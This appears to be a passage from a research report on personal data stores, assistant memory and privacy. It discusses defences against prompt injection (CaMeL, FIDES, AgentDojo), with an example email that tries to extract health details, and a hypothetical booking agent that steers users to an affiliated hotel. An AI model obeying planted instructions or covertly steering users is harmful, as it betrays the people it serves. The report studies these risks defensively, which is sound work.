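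Altering the entry works poorly. If Charlie moved the appointment to 3:00, the assistant might offer Dana 2:00. Charlie could instead mark the whole afternoon as busy, which is safe but wastes free time. For example, if a 40-hour week is empty except for three one-hour health appointments in separate half-days, marking each four-hour half-day as busy blocks 12 hours instead of 3, so the user loses 9 of their 37 free hours, or 24%.

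Adding small errors works better for numbers such as age or income, provided that Charlie doesn't draw a new error each time. If it reported the user's weight with a fresh random error of about 4 kg, a provider that received 100 requests could average the weights and reduce the error to roughly 4/√100 = 0.4 kg. Using the same false weight every time would prevent this, though it might help the provider to recognise the user. Inrupt doesn't say which method Charlie uses. Some facts can't be approximated safely, because an error in a drug allergy, for example, could put the user in hospital.

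The nearest thing to a test of this approach comes from another company's product. Constantin (2026), in *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’*, reports that Opami, a Lisbon company, has launched a model that hides private data before an AI reads it. On Opami's own benchmark, the model missed 8.3% of the private data and Google's tool missed 59.5%. A company's benchmark tends to suit its own product, but even the better figure leaves a lot exposed. If a message contains ten private details and the tool misses each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

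1 − 0.917¹⁰ ≈ 58%

The calendar is an easier case because code can turn every entry into "busy" without having to understand it.

### Running the model near the data

The program that selects the data has to read all of it, so it matters where that program runs. It also matters where the main model runs, because a model on the user's phone or laptop can read the cardiology entry without the entry going to an AI company.

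Spadea, Carta and colleagues, in *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI*, propose a small language model that runs on the user's device and works with data from a Solid pod. In one example, a health agent detects signs of burnout in the user's sleep data and asks a scheduling agent to block out time for rest. The scheduling agent then negotiates with other people's agents without revealing why the time is blocked.

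It can do this because the agents exchange messages of fixed types, such as an offer or an acceptance. A message that contains only "offer, Friday, 10:00" has no field for a diagnosis. This is close to Lampson's idea of controlling the legitimate routes, and it would work just as well for a model in a data centre. But Dana probably uses ordinary email, where the assistant can write anything.

Spadea and colleagues have not tested the scheduling example. Their results predate the full integration with Solid and mostly concern federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending weight updates instead of their data. A model trained this way to predict financial distress scored 42.2% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A model trained on all the data in one place scored 42.4%, while models each trained on data from a single US state averaged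 33.3%. Keeping data apart during training therefore lowered the score only slightly in this case, but the experiment did not test what an assistant would put in an email.

A model small enough for a phone is also less capable. In Murshed's tests, outdated entries misled the smaller model far more often than the larger one. A calendar assistant with the same weakness might schedule a meeting around the old time of an appointment that had moved.

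With protected hardware, an assistant can use a larger model. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to see into. The processor also signs a statement identifying the running program, and the user's device can check this statement before sending any data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses similar checks for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Users have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken into several kinds of sealed area.

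Running the model on a phone or in a sealed area can keep the provider from seeing the appointment, but Dana might still see it. The signed statement can prove that a particular model is running, but not that the model will leave cardiology out of its reply.

### Checking each action against a label

A third approach lets the software read the sensitive entry and checks what happens to it afterwards. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built a system of this kind, called CaMeL, at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. If the user asks it to answer Dana's email and suggest a time, it works roughly as follows:

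1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email or the calendar, and writes a short program: fetch the email, find out how long the meeting is, read the calendar, work out the free times, send a reply to Dana.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. Where a step requires reading text, such as finding the length of the meeting, a second model does it. This model can't send email or use any other tool.
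3. The software labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before it sends the reply, the software compares the labels on the contents with the recipient, and blocks the email or asks the user if they don't match.

Dana's sentence about including the details of any conflicts can't change the program, because the planning model finished writing it without reading the email. The second model might be fooled into giving the wrong meeting length, but it can't email anyone.

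The labels cause trouble even without an attack. A value *y* computed from several records may go only to people who may read all of them:

Readers(*y*) = Readers(*d*₁) ∩ Readers(*d*₂) ∩ … ∩ Readers(*d*ₙ)

Suppose colleagues may read the user's work appointments but only the user may read the health ones. The list of free times depends on both, so only the user may read it, and the software won't send Dana any times. Somebody has to write an exception that lets one piece of code release free times and nothing else. Unlike a model, that code can be a few lines long, so an auditor can check it.

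*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model read results as it works. FIDES labels the model's whole context, and the label becomes stricter whenever the model reads something sensitive. To avoid this, FIDES can put a result in a variable that the model can pass to a tool without reading. The planning model can also have a separate model examine the variable and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer to "Is the user free at two on Thursday?" reveals one bit of information about the calendar, and a developer may decide to let the assistant share that with Dana. But once the planning model has read "Cardiology follow-up", it can't email Dana from that context without an exception or the user's approval.

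Both teams tested their systems, CaMeL and FIDES, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, calendars, banking and travel bookings while reading text that an attacker has planted to divert them. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. FIDES completed a broad range of the tasks while enforcing its rules. These results are from 2025, and newer models may be better at writing the programs CaMeL depends on. The benchmark mainly tests whether an outsider can hijack the agent, so the scores don't measure how often an assistant would disclose a health appointment on its own.

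CaMeL does worst on tasks whose steps depend on something the agent has to read first. A user might reasonably say, "Do whatever Dana asks in her email," but CaMeL can't plan those actions in advance, and a system that let Dana's email determine them would have the same flaw as Hardy's compiler.

Labels also have to be correct. If the entry says only "Dr Okafor, 2:00" and sits among the work appointments, nothing would cause either system to protect it. A pod could add some labels automatically, for example by marking everything in the health folder. Spadea and colleagues suggest storing usage rules alongside each piece of data. The label would then stay with the entry when it leaves the pod, but it would protect the entry only if the receiving software applied the rules.

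### The calendar under each remedy

The table shows what would happen to four requests if the selecting software passed on only busy times, the model on the phone had no other protection, and the labels were correct.

| Request | Busy times only | Model on the phone | Labels checked before sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer Dana a time | Works | Works | Works if free times have an exception |
| Dana's email asks for the reason for any conflict | The model doesn't know it | The model may reveal it | The software blocks it |
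| The user asks what to do before Thursday's appointment | The model can't help | Works | Works |
| The user asks the assistant to tell their sister about the appointment | The model can't help | Works | Works if the user approves |

Sending only busy times would be enough for someone who only wants a scheduler. It needs no new research, and an auditor could check the code in an afternoon. Labels make more sense for an assistant that also discusses the user's health, because it needs to read the entry for one purpose and withhold it for another. Either approach can be combined with running the model on the phone, but this makes the assistant less capable, so it is worth doing mainly for users who don't want the provider to see their appointments.

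Every version that answers Dana reveals something about the user's schedule. If Thursday afternoons are unavailable for six weeks in a row, she may guess that the user is having treatment. Labelling the data wouldn't prevent this, because the user has approved the release of free times. Offering two possible times instead of the full list would reveal less, but would require another round of emails if neither suits her.

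## What happened when personal data stores were deployed

Every remedy for the calendar problem requires work from the user, who has to put health appointments in a separate folder, approve the assistant's request, choose an expiry date and check the log now and then. The seventh condition is that someone does this work. Companies, broadcasters and governments have offered people their own data stores for more than a decade, so there is some record of how many accepted. Most of that record concerns sharing data with ordinary services, such as recruitment agencies and television channels, rather than with AI assistants.

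### A server that people joined and left

The least flattering usage figures come from Melvin Carvalho, a developer in the Solid community who ran the first and largest public Solid server for about two and a half years. In October 2024, he wrote on a web standards mailing list that 50,000 to 100,000 people had signed up for a pod on the server, but fewer than 100 used it each day (Carvalho, 2024). He blamed most of the loss on bugs, especially in the login system.

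Fewer than 100 daily users is at most 0.2% of the sign-ups. But daily use may be too strict a measure for a data store, since someone who opened their pod once a month to check permissions would be using it sensibly. If every user did that, 100 a day would mean about 3,000 a month, or 3% to 6% of the sign-ups. Even on this most generous reading, more than nine in ten pods were idle.

These are one operator's recollections, and the sign-up figure could be off by a factor of two. Carvalho also didn't say how anyone had established why people left. Bugs are a plausible explanation, though, and they matter for oversight because a person who can't log in can't see what a store holds, check who has read it, correct an entry or withdraw a permission. If bugs did drive people away, the server's history is better evidence about unfinished software than about whether people want control of their data.

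### Flanders offers everyone a pod

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, had more money and better software. Its government's digital agency, Digital Flanders, partnered with Inrupt in 2021. A year later, Kuesel (2022) announced on Inrupt's website, in *Digital Flanders Reconnects Citizens With Their Data Through Inrupt’s Solid Server*, that all 6.5 million citizens would be able to activate a pod. That figure is the region's population, not the number of users.

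Kuesel described two projects. MyDigitalMove let people who moved have their new address copied from the national register into their pod and then choose which organisations received it. MyProfessionalData would let employees pass diplomas, salary slips and similar papers to a new employer.

The Flemish Parliament voted unanimously in December 2022 to set up a public company to run such services. The company launched in May 2023 as Athumi. The trade magazine Computable reported that Flanders was investing €20 million and that the company had to break even by 2026. Athumi hoped to serve about 5,000 businesses and handle a million transactions by the end of the year.

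*Jaarverslag 2023*, the first annual report of the public company Athumi, counts 5,332 businesses and 913,000 transactions. But Athumi ran four data platforms, and three had little to do with personal data stores. One shows construction crews where cables and pipes are buried, and it handled 283,229 requests that year. The other two cover property sales and roadworks. Athumi's own revenue was only €289,387, and it lost €4.3 million after other income. A loss isn't surprising in a new public company's first year, and the accounts don't separate the personal data stores from the rest of the business.

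The first pod service in production let job applicants give the recruitment agency Randstad permission to see a certified digital copy of their diploma for a particular application. Athumi launched it in May 2023, though Computable still called it a pilot and reported that the two companies had yet to work out a commercial agreement. Researchers tested a working demonstration with ten people, who liked having less paperwork but struggled to understand what a personal data store was.

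Proof of student status came next. Students need it for holiday jobs, discounts and rented rooms. The data come from the government's education agency, and the student approves each use in itsme, a Belgian identity app. Computable reported that a first version was due in the summer of 2024 and the full launch in the autumn. Randstad, Manpower and the supermarket company Colruyt were among the firms helping to make the data useful to employers.

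Using itsme avoided the kind of login system that had troubled the public server. By January 2025 the app had seven million registered users, more than 80% of Belgian adults, according to Biometric Update's *Belgian digital identity app itsme becomes free for Flemish public sector*. So most people in Flanders already had the means to approve a request, but Athumi's annual report doesn't include a count of how many did.

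Athumi had meanwhile shifted its pitch towards companies. When Athumi renewed its contract for three years in March 2024, Inrupt (2024) said the purpose was to meet business demand for pods. In June 2026, Athumi's chief executive and chief technology officer presented *Sovereign Data Spaces* (De Vidts and Van Den Brande, 2026) to IT managers. One slide describes data pods, in capital letters, as "not a silver bullet", and the next describes them as "a powerful building block".

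The same slides report 13,396 connected organisations in seven sectors and more than 23 million transactions. They put the benefits of Athumi's work at €86.8 million and the costs at €18.5 million. These figures cover the whole company, including its maps of buried pipes, and the slides don't give the number of total or active pods. If one transaction in a thousand involved a pod, there would have been about 23,000 pod transactions, a respectable number for a new service, but the actual number could be far lower.

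Four years after the announcement about 6.5 million citizens, the public company has not published how many people use the Flemish pods. It publishes its transactions to the nearest million, so it would probably have published the number of users too if that number were impressive. Still, this evidence is not enough to call the pods a failure.

### British pilots and companies

In November 2020, Inrupt named the BBC, the National Health Service (NHS), the bank NatWest and Flanders as early users of its server software. All three British projects were pilots.

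The BBC's trials of personal data stores went furthest in public. Inrupt and the BBC built a trial application that let people watch television with friends online and kept each viewer's BBC viewing data in a personal data store, or pod. Another application, the Cross Media Profiler, used data from services such as Spotify and Instagram to recommend BBC programmes. Researchers showed a prototype to 23 people in focus groups, who valued the transparency and control but found it hard to follow where the data went. *Understanding User Perceptions of Personal Data Stores* (Theys, Mechant and colleagues, 2025) reports that users judged the BBC's trials favourably but that none reached full deployment.

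The NHS pilot, in Greater Manchester, was for people with dementia. Their pods were meant to hold notes about their needs and preferences alongside information from their health records, so that carers could see both. These notes are more like an assistant's memory than a diploma is, because a wrong note could affect a patient's care and the family might be the only people able to spot it. A published count of errors found and corrected would be useful evidence, but none seems to exist. Inrupt says only that the bank's pods gave customers more control over how and when their data were used.

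*Personal information management systems* (Janssen, Cobbe and Singh, 2020) examined three older British ventures at a time when hopes for personal data stores were high. The ventures sold stores directly to the public or to organisations that served the public. Hub of All Things had grown out of a university research project and become part of a company called Dataswift. Mydex charged organisations an annual fee and a fee for each data exchange. Digi.me, whose stores ran in the cloud, took a share of what apps earned and sold some extra functions to users. The paper described business models across the field as unclear.

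Five years later, Theys and colleagues wrote that personal data stores were not yet widely adopted. They still listed digi.me as a working service, but with the narrower job of collecting medical records for people in the Netherlands. Like the store used for Flemish diplomas, it had one clear use. Reliable figures on active users are hard to find for digi.me, and harder still for Mydex and Hub of All Things, so we can't tell from their histories how often people withdrew permissions.

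| Project | Dates | What the store held | Run by | Known use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Solid server | About two and a half years, before October 2024 | Any files | Carvalho | 50,000–100,000 sign-ups, under 100 daily users | Most people left |
| Diploma sharing | From May 2023 | Certified diplomas | Athumi | Unknown | In production from launch |
| Student certificates | Launch planned for autumn 2024 | Proof of enrolment | Athumi | Unknown | Announced as a full service |
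| BBC trials | By 2023 | Viewing and listening histories | BBC | 23 people in focus groups for one trial | Never fully deployed |
| NHS dementia pilot | From 2021 | Care preferences and health data | NHS and Inrupt | Unknown | No known evaluation |
| NatWest pilot | Announced 2020 | Customer data | NatWest and Inrupt | Unknown | No known evaluation |

### Consent at scale in India

India has had far more success with consent-based sharing, without giving anyone a store. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, wrote the rules for "account aggregators" in 2016, and the network opened in September 2021 with eight banks. Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants to see six months of bank statements:

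1. The lender sends a request to an account aggregator, a company that the central bank licenses for this purpose. The request states which data it wants, for what purpose, how often and until when.
2. The shopkeeper approves or refuses in the aggregator's app.
3. The aggregator passes the approval to the shopkeeper's bank.
4. The bank encrypts the statements and sends them through the aggregator to the lender. The aggregator may neither read nor keep them.
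5. The shopkeeper can see the consent in the app and revoke it, which stops further requests.

By September 2025, more than 100 million users had linked an account, according to India's finance ministry. That is about a thousand times as many as on the public Solid server, though linking an account once doesn't make someone a regular user.

The shopkeeper went through the consent screen to get a loan, and didn't have to be interested in a new way of managing data. Lenders also had a reason to join, because they got statements directly from the bank instead of scanned pages that an applicant might have altered. To deal with institutions that would rather receive data than supply it, the regulator has since 2023 required any regulated firm that receives data through the network to also supply the relevant data it holds.

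The Indian system handles one oversight task well, limiting who gets the data. If the bank's record is wrong, the shopkeeper still has to persuade the bank to change it. The number of consents doesn't show how carefully people read them. Someone who urgently needs money will probably approve whatever the lender asks for, because they may lose the loan if they refuse. A user whose assistant won't work without access to their whole inbox would be in much the same position.

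### What people in Flanders said they wanted

Flanders has also produced the best surveys of public opinion on such stores. For *SOLIDMonitor*, Maes, Bourgeus and colleagues (2024) gave 2,500 people a short description of a personal data store and then questioned them online in July and August 2024. Seven in ten liked the idea, and half expected to use one. The previous edition (Maes, Bourgeus and De Wolf, 2023) found the same shares among another 2,500 people, as did the 2022 edition. Opinion had not changed after three years of government publicity and a public launch.

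People were less keen on particular uses. In the 2024 survey, 642 of the respondents were told about a store connected to an AI assistant, and only 24% of them intended to use it, though the share was 44% among those aged 18 to 24. Of all 642, 38% wouldn't share with such an assistant any of the listed kinds of data, which ranged from heart rate to tax returns, and 17% would share their chat messages. Just under half thought the arrangement would give them more insight into how their data were used, and 44% thought it would give them more control.

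The 24% figure may understate interest in a simpler product. The description was of an assistant that might talk to people constantly, that they might form an emotional bond with, and that could draw on their deepest desires and fears. Someone who only wanted help with a calendar could reasonably have said no.

When asked who should control their data, 61% of respondents wanted to do it themselves, 32% wanted help from an algorithm that learned their preferences, and 7% would leave it to an organisation they trusted. But among those aged 18 to 24, 55% chose the algorithm's help. 65% of respondents would trust the Flemish government to provide a store, while 8% would trust international internet companies such as Google and Microsoft, which now run some of the most widely used assistants.

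People can say in a survey that they would use a store without having to follow through, so Theys and colleagues later watched people use a store or a mock-up of one. They first collected 2,335 survey responses in the summer of 2023, asking people to judge written descriptions of stores for job applications, media, finance and health. Health was the most popular by about a point on a seven-point scale. 85% would share their medical history with a doctor, whereas 38% would share their viewing history with a streaming service to get better recommendations. People's willingness to share depended more on who was asking than on how private the information was.

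The researchers then built a clickable mock-up, had ten experts review it, and tested it with 17 people aged 18 to 44 for about an hour each. The mock-up had no working software or real data behind it. It included a page that listed every permission, with a switch to withdraw each one, and an advanced page for setting general rules, such as refusing all requests to use data for advertising.

Most of the 17 participants liked the list and its switches, but most found the advanced page overwhelming. The general rules on that page were supposed to save them work, but a user who gives up on the page has to decide each request separately.

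People who had tried the mock-up were also more willing to share their data. Among testers, 64% were willing to share information about investments, compared with 18% of survey respondents. Theys and colleagues treat this as exploratory, since they were comparing 17 people with hundreds, and the testers were somewhat more educated. The testers also had an interviewer with them and saw a tidy demonstration in which sharing always brought a benefit. The result may show that people understand a store better once they have used one, or equally that a good interface makes people more willing to share data, which isn't the same as making them better at controlling it.

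Several testers worried about putting all their data in one place. One pointed out that a single stolen password would open their medical records, bank details and home address. Splitting the store by subject would limit the damage, as Theys and colleagues suggest, but would reduce the convenience that attracted people to it.

### Why public bodies hesitated

A personal data store is useful only if organisations connect to it, but each has a reason to wait for the others. The first to join gives up control over its data and gets little in return until more people have put data in their stores.

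For *Citizen-Centric Personal Data Storage in The Public Sector*, Vandercruysse, D'Hauwers and Bourgeus (2023) asked Flemish officials about personal data stores. They approached 135 local, regional and federal bodies and got 13 interviews, most in December 2022. Many of the others declined because their IT wasn't advanced enough or they made little use of personal data. The 13 are therefore probably better prepared than average, so their doubts deserve some weight.

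The officials interviewed saw advantages in personal data stores. One local official admitted that there were probably spreadsheets of personal data in places where the municipality would rather not have them. Another complained of collecting email addresses from many sources, none of them authoritative. The officials expected that if each citizen kept one current copy of their data, a correction would reach every office that used it. This is the strongest argument for shared storage in the interviews, but none of the officials reported having tried it.

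Money and staffing were obstacles, and the officials also disliked depending on consent. A city needs a person's name to issue a driving licence, whether or not that person wants to share it, and someone committing fraud would refuse to share their data. One official feared that if help depended on people actively sharing their data, those most in need would miss out.

Others doubted that everyone could manage a pod. One described visitors who hand their bank card to the receptionist and ask to make a payment. Such people would need an offline alternative and a way to appoint someone to act for them. Some people use AI assistants because they find forms and settings difficult, and they would need the same help. If only confident users could operate a store, the others would have less oversight than they appear to have.

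### The objection that users have to do the work

Janssen and colleagues object to the whole approach, arguing that personal data stores still leave people responsible for protecting their own privacy and for any failure to do so. Better information doesn't solve this, because a person may understand that an app requests their sleep data without foreseeing that the app's owner could use it to influence them. Even experts find it hard to notice when an app's owner has broken its promises.

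Their second argument doesn't depend on how capable the user is. A store can show the user what data leaves it and who first receives that data, but little of what happens afterward. The company behind the store may not see much either, because it often has no access to people's stores. This protects privacy, and giving the company access would create a back door. If the company earns money from the apps, it may also be reluctant to remove one.

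Third, organisations that collect data from many stores can compare thousands of people, while each user sees only their own records. An app's owner may learn, for instance, that people who sleep badly buy more on credit, which users could not learn from their own pods. Some records also concern other people. The false penicillin note was about a parent but came from a chat about their son, who has an interest in that data but no control over the parent's store.

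Supporters of personal stores can now reply that an assistant could make most of these decisions, an argument that was less convincing in 2020. If 20 services each made ten requests a year, the user would face 200 decisions, which would take more than three hours at a minute each. An assistant that settled nine in ten of them according to the user's wishes would reduce that to 20 minutes. Inrupt's planned assistant, Charlie, fits this idea. The survey figures suggest some demand, particularly among young people, and the reaction to the advanced settings page suggests that people would rather say what they want in ordinary words than configure settings.

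This answers the complaint about effort fairly well, but not the other two. Neither the assistant nor its user can see inside a lender's database, and the assistant doesn't learn what the lender knows about other people unless many users' assistants pool their findings.

Having an assistant judge data requests also adds a program that needs overseeing. To judge requests for health data, the assistant has to know what health data there are, and the user may not notice a mistaken refusal or approval because they have stopped checking. Janssen and colleagues mention a more modest remedy, in which a consumer group or another trusted body publishes ready-made rules that people can adopt. Ordinary code could apply these rules first and leave only the doubtful cases to the assistant. The user should be able to see the decisions made by both the code and the assistant.

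### What the deployments can show about overseeing AI

Low uptake is bad news for anyone who hopes that millions of users will each watch over their own assistant. It says much less about whether a store would help the people who did use it. For a false entry such as the penicillin note, the share of cases that users put right is roughly

*u* × *n* × *c*

where *u* is the chance that the user looks at the entry, *n* is the chance that they recognise it as false, and *c* is the chance that correcting it changes what the assistant does. If *u* is 2%, *n* is 80% and *c* is 90%, users correct about 1.4% of such errors. The figures from the public server say something about *u*, and even that is for a product with a broken login. None of the deployments measured *n* or *c*.

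Users of the diploma service could not usefully correct their data themselves, because it came certified from an official source. A graduate whose diploma has the wrong date has to go to the education authorities, since editing the copy in their pod would make the certificate worthless. With an assistant's memory, however, the user usually knows best what is correct. We can therefore learn little about correction from the Flemish experience with sharing.

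The value of *u* can also change. People may ignore a control for years and then need it badly when an assistant gives them strange medical advice. Theys and colleagues make this point about advanced controls, which they think should exist even if most users never touch them. Estonia's experience with access logs also suggests that people check after something has gone wrong. A count of daily users would miss this. A better measure would be how many people with reason to complain could find and fix the cause.

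Nor does the seventh condition require every user to take part. Suppose 300 people let an outside auditor compare their stores with what they know to be true, and a provider's software makes a certain kind of mistake in 1% of accounts. The chance that at least one of the 300 is affected is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A few hundred volunteers could reveal a fault that affects a million people, if they resemble the other users and the auditor recognises the fault. The public Solid server had far too few daily users for a consumer business, but only slightly too few for this kind of audit.

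A pilot could measure all three factors directly. With participants' consent, researchers could add a harmless false entry to each person's memory, such as the wrong favourite football team, and record who noticed it within a month, who corrected it and what the assistant said afterwards. Half of the participants would use the provider's own memory page and half would use a separate store. If 10% corrected the error in one group and 20% in the other, about 200 people per group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 400 is fewer than the 642 people whom the Flemish researchers asked to imagine such an assistant.

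## Who holds the store and who can then oversee the assistant

The company that runs the assistant, the user, or an independent intermediary the user picks can hold the penicillin note. Few people have kept their own stores so far, so much of this comparison is about what each arrangement would allow if people used it.

The table assumes that the store is complete and that whoever holds it logs every access. It leaves out correcting and limiting for outside auditors, because they can only report what they find.

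| Overseer and task | Provider holds the store | User holds it | Intermediary holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: seeing | What the provider chooses to show | Everything | Everything, if the contract says so |
| User: tracing | Only if the provider shares its logs | Which records left the store, and when | Which records left the store, and when |
| User: correcting or deleting | Through the provider's settings | Directly | Through the intermediary's settings |
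| User: limiting | Through the provider's settings | With their own rules | With their own rules, which the intermediary enforces |
| Provider: seeing | All accounts | Only the records in each request | Only the records in each request |
| Provider: tracing | From the stored note to the answer | From the request to the answer | From the request to the answer |
| Provider: correcting or deleting | Directly | Has to ask the user | Has to ask the intermediary |
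| Provider: limiting | At the store and the model | At the model only | At the model only |
| Auditor: seeing and tracing | All accounts, if the provider agrees | One store for each user who agrees | Many stores, if the intermediary and its users agree |
| Regulator: seeing and tracing | Can demand the provider's records | Can demand whatever the provider kept | Can demand records from both companies |
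| Regulator: correcting and limiting | Can give the provider orders | Can give orders about the model, but hardly about a private store | Can give both companies orders |

When the provider doesn't hold the store, users and auditors also don't need its permission to run with-and-without tests. They control which records reach the model, so they can leave the note out and repeat the question, as long as the provider still offers the same model. The provider may add its own instructions to the context, but these should be the same in both sets of runs.

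### Faults that one user can't see

Suppose a memory system attributes a child's allergy to the parent in one account in 10,000. A provider with 100 million accounts has 10,000 of these errors on its servers, and its engineers can look for them by comparing entries with the chats they came from. An auditor with 300 volunteers would probably find a fault that affects 1% of accounts, but for this one the chance that it affects any of the volunteers is only

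1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

The auditor would need about 30,000 volunteers to raise it to 95%. If they all kept their memories in pods with the same interface, one program could examine every store, whichever assistant each person used. The auditor would still need permission from all 30,000, whereas Dash and colleagues had data from only 80 people for their study of ChatGPT's memories. A good argument for having an intermediary is that it could put the request to all its users on one screen. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which promotes moving personal data between services, has taken an interest in this use of portable data. Its *Data portability and researcher access* (2026) mentions Pardner, a toolkit that DTI brought to discussions of the subject.

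Misuse is harder to detect for a provider that doesn't hold the memory store. If the provider keeps nothing between sessions, it can judge only the current conversation, which may look ordinary even when a month of conversations would not. The provider could give up the store but keep a separate safety log for a fixed period and tell users that it does. Users would then no longer have the only copy of their data, which would disappoint anyone who wanted a provider that keeps nothing. None of the proposals for user-held memory includes a measurement of how much misuse would go unnoticed, so it is hard to say how long the provider would need to keep the log.

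The provider's wide view is less useful when the provider causes the problem. In *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 policy brief from Stanford HAI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King imagine a travel-booking agent that reserves a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. They consider private lawsuits inadequate against this kind of steering because users can't see it and each usually loses little.

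Suppose that, between equally good hotels, the agent picks the affiliated one 60% of the time instead of 50%. An auditor would need about 200 bookings for an 80% chance of detecting this. A user who travels five times a year would take 40 years to make that many, but 40 such users could pool their records and have enough after one year. The provider already has enough bookings but little reason to publish the result. Pooled records from user-held stores could therefore expose the steering, but only if the agent saves the hotels it rejected and the one it chose, rather than just facts about the user.

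Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to require companies to tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, when an agent acts without authority, causes financial damage or seriously departs from its instructions. These reports would let the regulator see incidents across many accounts, wherever the memory is stored. But a provider that doesn't hold the store might miss some incidents, so users and intermediaries would need a way to report them too.

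### The case for each holder, and who profits

Google's argument for letting the provider hold the store is that it makes the assistant more useful. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) describes how Gemini can combine past chats with Gmail, Photos and search history if the user has granted access. Someone who once compared hotels in Barcelona might get an itinerary around the neighbourhood they chose. Users don't have to set up a store themselves, and they know which company to complain to when something goes wrong.

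Google also earns most of its money from advertising. In September, MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) told its advertising-trade readers to expect "a substantial impact for advertisers". Memory also keeps customers. In *OpenAI's Memory Trap*, Bruce (2025) quotes the investor Jeff Morris Jr., who expects the companies that "win memory" to gain "retention, defensibility" and powerful network effects.

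John Bruce, who runs Inrupt, uses the quotation as a warning. He argues that people will come to reach every shop and service through an assistant that knows them well, and that the more it learns, the less likely they are to leave. His remedy is a wallet built on Solid, which the user controls and any compliant service can read with permission. Inrupt sells that wallet, and Bruce promises businesses that they could deal with customers directly without paying a gatekeeper. Inrupt has little reason to dwell on what a provider can no longer detect without looking across accounts.

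Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, describe a memory "hub", an intermediary that the user chooses and that different apps read from and write to. The hub would hold conversations, summaries and logs of the tools an assistant used. Apps would connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to outside data and tools. Moure and colleagues model the hub's security on open banking and see the main difficulty as giving companies a reason to let memory leave their systems.

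MCP on its own would not make such a hub safe. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it makes authorization optional and doesn't limit what companies do with the data afterwards. They compare MCP to early smartphones, whose software let apps copy personal data for several years before Apple and Google gave users proper controls.

An intermediary has interests of its own. It may charge the user or the apps, and charging the apps gives it a reason to approve them. It can also go bankrupt or sell itself to a company the user dislikes. India's account aggregators avoid some of these problems because they may not keep the data they pass on, but a memory hub has to keep it. Stanford HAI worries mainly about the alternative, in which a few model providers hold everyone's memory and schools and clinics have to rent access to information about their own users. Amazon Web Services, one of the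 workshop's organisers, sells cloud storage and might profit from independent stores.

### What moves when a user changes assistants

Bruce wrote in June 2025, before Google offered a way to import memories from other assistants. Google introduced one on 26 March 2026, at first outside Europe. It reached the United Kingdom from 29 April, according to PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* (2026). The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* also reported the extension. Google was still promoting the feature on 19 November in *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026).

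Gemini accepts either a summary or a full chat history from another assistant. For the summary, the user copies a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant and pastes the reply back. 9to5Google's *Gemini now lets you import chats and memory from other AI apps* reproduces the prompt, an instruction to "sum up what you know about me" under five headings: demographics, interests and preferences, relationships, dated events and plans, and instructions. There is no heading for health, so the summary might omit a penicillin allergy.

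Claude's import works similarly but uses a more demanding prompt. The prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* instructs the old assistant to list every memory without summarising or omitting anything, then confirm that the list is complete. Claude extracts what it considers key from the pasted text. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

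In both cases, the exported text is an ordinary answer from the old model. In the earlier notation, with *q* as the export prompt, it is

*s* = *f*(*w*, *v*, *q*)

The model can report only what the old provider's software put in the view, *v*, and may leave some of that out. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT a general question about what it remembered, its answer included 26 of the 67 attributes they eventually found. The import prompts are much more detailed and may draw out more, but the old assistant's statement that its list is complete is weak evidence.

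In its prompt, Google asks for a quotation and a date to support each entry. The quotation could help a user notice that the entry "allergic to penicillin" came from a sentence about their son. But the model also writes the quotation and could get it wrong, so a careful user would check it against the original chat.

Moving the full history avoids most of these losses. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says that users can upload up to five ZIP files a day, each up to 5 GB, of chats downloaded from services such as ChatGPT or Claude. But a user who deleted the false note and forgot to delete the chat about the rash would import that chat too, and Gemini could make the same mistake. Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models, so old conversations could end up in new weights.

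Companies are more eager to import memory than to make it generally portable. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that a first conversation with Claude will feel "like your hundredth". Anthropic doesn't let people import a Claude export into another personal Claude account, though they can upload the same file to Gemini.

Someone who moves a whole chat history may want to leave parts of it behind. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, built an open-source tool for this called Selective Memory. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that the tool reads a ChatGPT or Claude export on the user's own device and flags conversations that may be sensitive. The user decides which to keep and what to redact, and gets a clean file to upload.

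The tool uses simple keyword and pattern rules instead of a language model, so anyone can check exactly what it looks for. But it could miss someone who describes an illness without naming it. Users have to install Python, a programming language, and review conversations one at a time. CDT presents the tool as a demonstration for AI companies to copy. Tech and Social Cohesion adds that the downloaded file is dangerous for some people, such as an activist whose phone soldiers might search at a checkpoint.

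None of these imports deletes anything from the old provider. Suppose the user moves the penicillin note to Gemini by copying a summary. The old assistant still has the note and the chat about the rash, plus a third copy in the chat where it wrote the summary. Gemini creates a chat for the pasted text and saves the details for later use. The error is now in five places at two companies, and correcting it at one company does not correct it at the other.

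A direct transfer between companies could at least include a list of the data moved. European law already provides for direct transfers, but DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) reports that they remain rare, while downloads are common. DTI doubts that technical difficulty is the reason. It runs a registry for checking whether companies that receive direct transfers store the data securely and use it as they promised.

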